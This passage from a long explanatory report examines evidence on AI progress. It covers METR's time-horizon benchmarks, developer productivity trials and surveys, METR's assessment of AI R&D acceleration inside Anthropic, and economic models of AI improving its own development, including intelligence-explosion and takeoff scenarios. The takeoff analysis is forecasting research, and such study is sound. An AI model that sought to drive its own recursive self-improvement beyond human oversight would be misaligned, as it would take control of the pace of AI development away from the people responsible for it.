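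METR uses empirical evidence to defend human completion time as a measure of task difficulty. In its 2025 paper, the logarithm of that time accounted for about 83% of the variation in models' average success across tasks, so human time was a good guide to difficulty among the tasks METR chose. Long tasks may be harder for models partly because training data contains fewer complete examples of them.

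Task length only partly predicts whether a given model will succeed. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The differences between fields are larger. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but the horizons themselves differed, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The film example is therefore a good reason not to apply the 27-hour figure to all mental work, but it doesn't undermine the trend in software.

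The people METR timed also had less background knowledge than someone doing the same work in their own job. METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. At ten times faster, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to less than three hours of the specialist's work. AI systems would close that gap in a year at the recent pace of improvement, or in almost two years at the older pace.

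Marcus also objects to the 50% success rate, which he calls arbitrary. He thinks reliability is the central problem with generative AI and that a chart that allows half of all attempts to fail cannot address it. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter but have grown at a very similar rate. In the example with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is a tenth as long. Requiring 80% success would then delay any milestone by 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the recent pace.

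METR has no useful time-horizon figure for jobs that need 99% reliability. The formula would give the same model a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, or about seven minutes if the slope were 1, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumed curve. Measuring it properly would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at lower reliability, but this is an extrapolation.

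How much reliability matters depends on the work. A payroll system that works half the time is useless, but an agent can try again when someone can easily recognise a correct answer. GPT-5's results show a limit to retrying, because another attempt doesn't help with tasks on which the model always fails. *General capability* argues that for something like a scientific breakthrough, any success rate above zero would be transformative. A mathematician, for example, would be delighted with a model that proved one in every twenty famous conjectures it tried.

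### Running out of long tasks

Until November, none of METR's roughly 230 tasks was longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that lasted eight hours or more, and had estimated the length of the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

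As models approached the end of the task set, small choices in the analysis had large effects. The same METR analysis of modelling assumptions tried several of them on Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was 12 hours:

- Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. This was mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public ones.
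- Counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success cut the 50% horizon to nine hours and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

The second result looks absurd, since a model that did better on easy tasks would get a lower score. The formula gives failure on a very short task an extremely low probability, so a few careless mistakes on such tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises its estimate of success on long tasks.

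Correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about another 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. ErnestScribbler found a bias in the other direction, because METR calculates a task's length only from people who finished it. Accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. These corrections are large compared with the gap between one model and the next, but small compared with the growth in horizons since 2019.

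The new tasks behind the 27-hour figure relieve the shortage for now, but timing people on longer tasks will be expensive. Timing three people on each of 30 four-week tasks would take 14,400 hours, or more than seven working years, and some of them would fail to complete their tasks. A laboratory might release a better model before they finished. Kinniment and colleagues also report that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Once models do that, comparing them with those people no longer shows how much better the next model is.

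### Work that a program cannot mark

METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. They come with full instructions and a clear test of success, whereas most jobs involve other people and standards that no program can check. Models in the original study did worse on messier tasks, and Transformer points out that none had a success rate above 30% on the messiest half. In later work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their output as a whole. Software can pass every automatic test and still be too badly written for anyone to want to maintain it.

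A gap of this kind doesn't by itself undermine a forecast. If AI's time horizon is always ten times shorter on messy work, it reaches any given length there 3.3 doublings later. The forecast fails if AI also improves more slowly at messy work. Suppose the horizon doubles every 3.6 months on checkable tasks and every seven months on the rest. The gap would then triple every year, and METR's chart would become a steadily worse guide to how well AI can do ordinary jobs.

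The main question in interpreting the benchmark evidence is whether progress on tasks that can be checked predicts progress on tasks that cannot. One reason to doubt it is that reinforcement learning depends on checkable scores. Kapoor, Narayanan and Bommasani see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of work, and the lower success rates inside OpenAI are consistent with their view. One reason to expect at least some transfer is that habits useful in programming, such as noticing a mistake and starting again, also help in most other work.

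METR's November results on judgement give some support to each side. Its staff did not find the evaluations that models designed useful, yet METR now grades newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America. So models are improving at this sort of work, but two grades a year apart can't show whether they are improving as fast as they are at programming. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

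Experts could provide better evidence by grading open-ended work from people and several generations of models without knowing who or what produced it. Researchers who rely on METR's trend should expect models to match people's grades soon after matching them on checkable tasks, while those who see a growing gap between programming and open-ended work should expect models' grades to fall further behind their programming results. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

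## Trials and company records of AI at work

Trials and company records come closer than benchmarks to measuring AI's economic effect, which is how much more people get done when they use AI in their own jobs. Benchmarks measure what an agent can do alone on a prepared task.

The best-known trial found that AI slowed programmers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which METR funded and which followed 16 programmers. They picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, on open-source projects where they had an average of five years' experience. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, they estimated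 how long each task would take before they knew whether they could use AI on it, so METR could compare the actual times with an unbiased forecast.

The programmers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The slowdown is out of date as evidence about AI tools, since the best ones tested had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The more lasting result is that experienced people misjudged AI's effect by almost 40 percentage points on work they had just finished, which is a reason to be careful with every self-reported gain since.

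### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR repeated the trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%). METR (2026) thinks the true savings were probably larger, because programmers had begun to keep their best uses of AI out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Other people declined to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

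Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI would halve the time on five of them and make no difference to the rest. Using AI on all ten would cut the total from 100 hours to 75, a saving of 25%. If the programmer holds back from METR's study four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, METR will measure a drop from 60 hours to 55, a saving of about 8%.

Some programmers also ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken. All of these problems get worse as the tools improve. METR is considering going back to a simpler design in which it chooses the tasks itself, though that would be less realistic than the first trial.

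### What workers report

Surveys avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but they rely on workers' own estimates of its effect, which proved wrong in 2025. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the wording.

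AI can increase the speed of work more than its value because it changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon that would have taken two weeks by hand. But without AI nobody would have built the dashboard, and it may hardly improve the project.

METR suspects that even the lower figures are too high. Its own staff, who know the 2025 result best, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents reported at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both were overstating the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may also have been overrepresented.

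Staff at Anthropic report much larger productivity gains. The median in an internal survey in March 2026 was fourfold. By October, users of the company's most capable internal model reported an average gain of about twelvefold, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says that if the gain were really fourfold, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it at everything, including thinking and meetings. In April, he thought that was very unlikely.

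In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) also criticised the company's survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. It later called the twelvefold figure very weak evidence.

### From more code to faster research

Another approach is to measure what people produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In July, METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the size of the overstatement in a note that gives his own opinion, with which some of his colleagues disagree.

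Kwa wanted the researcher uplift, meaning how much more one researcher produces with AI than without it. His simplest model is:

uplift = M^β

*M* is the increase in code output, and *β* is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. If *M* is 8 and *β* is one half, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. The model assumes that AI helps only with code.

Nobody knows how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking about results, but Kwa found that this hardly affects the overall uplift. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time elsewhere, and on one set of assumptions they would spend only 17% of it coding. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they would need AI to make each hour of coding 23 times as productive, and the overall uplift would be 2.75. If extra code is a good substitute, they might code for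 83% of their time. A 4.8-fold speed-up in coding would then be enough, and the overall uplift would be 2.91.

Kwa's estimate depends more on how much the lines of code are worth. In the 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the company's real output has risen only 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate drops to about two. Researchers may also be writing programs they barely need. One reader of Kwa's note on LessWrong described testing far more product ideas than before but finding good ones only about as often. Kwa's central estimate, which allows for such problems, is 2.5.

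Even if that is right, Anthropic's models would not improve 2.5 times as fast. Research acceleration, AI's effect on how fast a whole laboratory's models improve, is usually smaller than researcher uplift because research also needs computation. A researcher who can write an experiment in a tenth of the time still has to wait for chips to run it. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers at leading companies said they expected computation for experiments to hold progress back even if the thinking available for AI research increased 900-fold.

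Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt to convert one quantity into the other:

research acceleration = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computation)^0.45

AI doesn't add chips, so the second factor is 1 when only AI's effect is counted. An uplift of 2.8 then gives an acceleration of about 1.8, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. The exponents are guesses, but the formula is a useful check on the Slack polls. If Anthropic's staff were 12 times as productive, the company's models should be improving almost four times as fast.

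### Choosing the next experiment

If computation limits research, a model that wastes less of it on uninformative experiments is as useful as more chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from programming. The model under test reads a research problem and describes an experiment in words. Another agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the result. The model then designs the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or five days have passed. Twenty-four human experts attempted the eight problems under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the model is compared with the best human attempt on each.

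A model that needs 20 hours of chip time to match what the expert achieved in 40 hours has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human run. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

There is no such acceleration in the quality of a model's final result, regardless of how long it takes. That quality has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant break. The two measures likely differ because scores improve slowly towards the end of a run. A model that does slightly better overall may therefore pass the expert's final score many hours early, so a modest gain in quality can greatly reduce the chip time needed. That reduction would be useful to a laboratory, but it doesn't show that the models are finding much better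 solutions.

Jaffe and Sherburn also read through the runs. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Jaffe and Sherburn found no method with a component new to the literature in 540 final submissions by models or in another 1,600 experiments. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the problems may not have required invention.

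*TasteVal* gives the model a problem, so it does not test the choice of problem, which is another part of research taste. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-generated research proposals with the papers that people in the same fields later published. The proposals often matched human papers on the problem and the reason for studying it, but much less often on the concrete approach. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap. This is weaker evidence than a finished experiment, because a proposal can differ from everything people published and still be good.

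### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, gives the closest look at a whole laboratory. METR's staff had access to company data from 12 August to 29 October, including the benchmark scores of unreleased models, training computation, headcount and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 people. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models.

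The central measurement is that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

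This result depends a good deal on unreleased models. Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 without the newest models. Mowshowitz concedes that, based on the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. That argument is hard to sustain when the later internal models are included, but outsiders cannot test those models.

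METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI has multiplied the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. By Greenblatt's formula, that requires a researcher uplift of about 2.5, the same as Kwa's central estimate. The match is partly luck, because Kwa was writing about the spring and AI was already helping Anthropic before October 2025. Still, two different kinds of evidence lead to similar figures, both far below twelve.

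Anthropic's redactions also make the 80% figure the hardest part of the report for outsiders to check. The unredacted material is better evidence for the acceleration than for the explanation of it. Anthropic's McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research, according to ETV Bharat.

METR lists several ways it could be wrong. AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, so progress on vaguer work may have sped up less. Anthropic may have been improving unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would make any later pace look fast. Causes other than AI probably contributed a lot to the acceleration in late 2025. METR could also be understating the acceleration if Anthropic is now automating more of its research. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid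 CEO's call to slowdown* that the team did not fully agree.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computation or data would stop progress within 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic shared more information.

### What OpenAI's records add

According to OpenAI's report of 18 November, AI agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October, while their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose faster, from 13% to 35%. Success varied more by kind of work than by month, from 25% for serving code to 35% for launching training runs and 79% for monitoring them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

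OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to give an agent. Researchers may have learned which tasks suit an agent, which would raise the success rate even if the models had not improved. They may also have started assigning more ambitious tasks, which would lower it. In its September report, OpenAI noted that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level work than before. It also found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

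OpenAI tried to get a more realistic valuation from its researchers by asking what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computation. A team willing to work with 60% of its people to keep its agents values them at least as much as a 1.7-fold increase in staff. The choice was hypothetical, but the question produced a much lower estimate than Anthropic's direct question about productivity.

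The main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models still came mostly from people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher's idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

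The overall rate of progress has risen much less than the use of agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index. Epoch AI's estimate from late 2024 onwards is 14 points a year. That is an increase of 17%, during a period when agents' working time per researcher grew more than tenfold.

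A sceptic could reasonably give this figure a lot of weight, but the comparison is imperfect. Epoch AI's period includes most of OpenAI's, which makes the two rates more similar. Epoch AI's period also begins after reasoning models had sped up progress, whereas METR's baseline for Anthropic goes back to March 2024. Nobody knows how fast progress would have been without the agents, and it might have slowed if new ideas are getting harder to find.

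### How readers reach opposite conclusions

Mowshowitz concludes from METR's report that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. Naam concludes from the same report and OpenAI's that AI is far less capable at real work than the influential forecasts assume.

Mowshowitz relies mainly on how fast finished models improve, and Naam on how often agents succeed at the work of developing them. Both can be right about what has happened so far. METR heard at Anthropic that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and less by working fully autonomously. An agent that fails at half its assignments can still save a researcher a lot of time if the failures are quick to spot. High failure rates are therefore poor evidence against the acceleration METR measured, but better evidence against the next step in the argument,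 that agents will replace the researchers.

The other dispute is over what caused the acceleration. According to Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and they leave open how much came from AI. This need not conflict with METR's 80%, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training computation, and not in other inputs such as computation for experiments, purchased data and staff. When a company buys more of all these inputs while its AI improves, the possible causes rise together, and benchmark scores alone can't separate them.

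Naam adds that much of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with rivals. A company that starts behind can improve quickly by reproducing what others have done, but has to slow down once it reaches the front. This explanation is weaker now that Anthropic sells the model that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranks first. If Anthropic's index keeps rising at the new rate, catching up will account for less and less of the rise.

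### A constant gap or a widening one

Naam's most important claim is that agents have much shorter time horizons on companies' in-house tasks than their benchmark scores suggest. He estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success on in-house tasks of about 16 minutes, after raising the company's figure to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible assignments. At Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, the figure is about nine minutes. The horizons he expects from benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

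The benchmark side of this comparison is an estimate. Naam gets almost nine hours (33 times 16 minutes) by converting index points into time horizons. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's measurements is four hours, for the older Claude Mythos Preview.

The size of the gap also depends on the success rate. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in OpenAI's two groups of tasks, METR's formula gives roughly these in-house horizons:

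| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are less reliable because they involve tasks much shorter than the ones used to fit the curve. With that caveat, METR's figure of 27 hours for the best public models is about 12 times OpenAI's 50% horizon in October. If specialists are up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, that alone might explain most of the 12-fold gap, but it would explain much less of a 33-fold gap.

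As with messy tasks, a constant gap only delays a forecast. A 33-fold gap takes about five doublings to close, which is 18 months at METR's recent pace and just under three years at the older one. At the recent pace, a forecast that agents will handle month-long research projects at the start of 2028 would move to the middle of 2029.

If the gap is widening, the delay has no fixed size. These are the dates when an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026 would reach 160 hours, or four working weeks:

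| In-house horizon doubles every | Date it reaches four working weeks |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months (the gap stays constant) | Mid-2029 |
| 7 months | Early 2032 |
| 19 months (the implied rate from March to October) | About 2041 |

Naam thinks the gap is widening, and finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. The implied horizons above support this, though mainly at the 80% level. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third. OpenAI's agents can now do much longer tasks some of the time, but the length of task they can do reliably has hardly increased.

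One result in *TasteVal* points the other way. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule, so the models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Both fell by slightly more than half, as would be expected if the gap were constant. But a test of two models on four problems could easily miss a widening gap.

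Seven months of data from one company are not enough to choose between 2029 and 2041, particularly when researchers keep changing what they delegate. OpenAI could largely remove the effect of those changes by giving each new model the same sample of real assignments and recording how long people take to complete them. Google has published its chart only once, so readers cannot tell whether its own gap has grown.

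## Models of AI speeding up its own development

Extending a doubling time into the future assumes that whatever drives the trend will stay much the same. That assumption may fail if AI takes over AI research, as in the loop Amodei described at Davos. Economists and forecasters have written equations for this loop, but people who accept the same equations can still expect either runaway progress or a slowdown, because the outcome depends on a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

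### The simplest version of the loop

Let *S* be the level of a laboratory's software, meaning how much AI work it gets from a fixed stock of chips, and let *R* be all the research done so far. The simplest model connects them with one exponent:

S = R^r

Each doubling of *R* multiplies *S* by 2^r, so *r* is low when new ideas are hard to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, the rate of research is proportional to *S*:

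dR/dt = k × S = k × R^r

Each time *R* doubles, the next doubling takes twice as much research, but the AI does research 2^r times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2 / 2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long, and progress keeps speeding up. If *r* is 0.8, each takes 1.15 times as long, and progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

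Suppose the first doubling of *R* takes six months. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, would take just under three years if *r* is 1.2 and about ten years if it is 0.8. If *r* is 1.2, the equation then gives infinitely many more doublings within one more year.

No real process could grow to infinity in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this would require the time for each round of AI self-improvement to shrink rapidly towards zero, but a large training run can take three months or more. Growth could still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite.

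The term "intelligence explosion" obscures this difference because researchers define it differently. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it for AI compressing years of progress into months or less. Their 22 or so co-authors include OpenAI's Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker possibility that AI is enough to speed up progress without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

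### Estimates of r

While research input grows at a steady rate, its running total grows at the same rate, so *r* can be read from two trends:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input

Both rates are logarithmic. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input has roughly tripled each year, based on estimates of laboratories' headcount and chips. With that assumption, the published rates of algorithmic progress they collected, together with the sixfold estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give very different values of *r*:

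| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Capability on many benchmarks | 6-fold | 1.6 |
| All stages of training, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The denominator of *r*, the growth in research input, is uncertain too. Laboratories don't publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If agents are now a substantial part of research input, that input is growing much faster than threefold a year, and the same progress would imply a lower *r*.

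Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated *r* for three subfields of AI and got central values from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide uncertainty. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, at the research organisation Forethought, argued the same year that fully automated research could well set off an acceleration. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then modelled this acceleration with a median *r* of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4, at which it would quickly die out, to 3.6, at which it would become explosive.

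Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* is in the range Ho and Whitfill found, and there is no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. In the simple model, the pace is proportional to S^((r−1)/r), where S is the level of software. For the pace to rise tenfold, software would have to become about 130 times better if *r* is 1.9, the top of the range, but a million times better if *r* is 1.2, the bottom. If software starts out improving sixfold a year, the first would take about one year and the second about three. Nobody knows whether a millionfold improvement is possible on the same chips.

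### Adding computing power

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and the simple model leaves experiments out. Economists usually combine two inputs with a formula that includes the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights on computing power *K* and research labour *L*, research output is:

F = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

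If σ is 0.5, this reduces to 2 / (1/K + 1/L). Set both inputs to 1, and output is 1. If *L* then grows without limit, 1/L disappears and output approaches 2, so unlimited research labour only doubles research. The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1, and above 1 there is none:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
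| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

The thousandfold column is plausible. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

Even if adding labour can raise research output without limit, AI progress may not accelerate. When the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is exactly 1 and the two have equal weights, quadrupling labour only doubles research output. In that case, if *r* measures the return to labour and computing power together, it must exceed 2, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate with a fixed supply of chips. All three of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* are below 2.

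Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what laboratories buy. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Laboratories bought much more computing power per researcher, as would be expected if the two are good substitutes, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

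Whitfill and Wu then counted only experiments close to the size of the best current model, which researchers may need because a trick that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The best models grew faster than chips became cheaper, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that researchers can't do without these experiments. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

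Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research computation for most years, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every laboratory and year. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could badly distort the second estimate. An Epoch AI analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues instead estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

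The underlying question is how small an experiment can be and still be informative. Researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might improve the extrapolation. But some algorithms work better at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training computation. When *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory gets more chips, so even a brilliant automated researcher would soon have ideas that the laboratory couldn't use.

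### How the AI Futures Model works

In the AI Futures Project's three-stage *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI's ability to speed up its own development depends in large part on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

In the first, the model predicts when AI will replace a laboratory's entire coding staff. The forecasters extend METR's time-horizon trend and guess what horizon such an "automated coder" would need. They adjust the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

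The second stage runs from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher, whose research taste matches that of the best human. As AI improves, it replaces the researchers with the weakest taste first, so the laboratory's average taste rises slowly at first and then quickly. The last stage runs from when people stop taking part in the research to superintelligence. In some simulations that takes months, and in others progress fizzles until the laboratory gets more chips.

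Research effort in this model is taste multiplied by the number of experiments. If *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, software improves at this rate:

dS/dt = taste × experiments × S^(1−β)

Taste rises as a power *m* of effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by software efficiency, S. With a fixed supply of chips, taste is proportional to S^m, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β). If *m* is greater than *β*, progress speeds up without more chips or faster coding, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. This is the same condition as in the simple model, with m/β in place of *r*.

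Better taste in choosing experiments can get around the ceiling in the two-input model. A thousand extra programmers would still have to wait for chips, but someone who picks experiments twice as well gets twice as much from each one. This depends on taste continuing to improve. If the best possible choice of experiment is only a few times better than what good researchers already choose, *m* will shrink towards zero and computing power will again limit the rate of progress.

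The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its model's parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, ran the model with his own parameter values and got a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year, and a 43% chance that it would within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, trusted the model less on how fast takeoff would be than on when it would begin.

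METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does without taste. It assumes that people concentrate on whatever AI can't yet do:

dS/dt = (L / (1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

*L* is human labour, *C* is computing power, and the exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much each contributes. *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, which rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. At 90% automation the same staff do ten times as much work, and at 99% they do a hundred times as much. Much of the speed-up therefore comes from automating the last few percent of tasks, which forecasters know least about.

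*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains why those last tasks matter. Better software can make AI labour cheaper or shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. When the tasks complement one another, cheaper AI soon stops helping unless that share shrinks too. In the strictest case, where research needs every task in fixed proportion, a laboratory whose people must still do a tenth of the work can go at most ten times as fast, however cheap its AI becomes. The analysis leaves out computing power for experiments, which could impose a lower limit.

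### The case for a rapid takeoff

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled led several forecasters to expect a takeoff much sooner. The most explicit argument came the next day from Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on its report. She estimates in three steps how much more productive researchers must be for overall progress to double:

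- Progress comes from training computation as well as better algorithms, and growth in computation hadn't accelerated. Algorithms must therefore have been improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She widens this to 2 to 3 because AI's share of the speed-up is uncertain.
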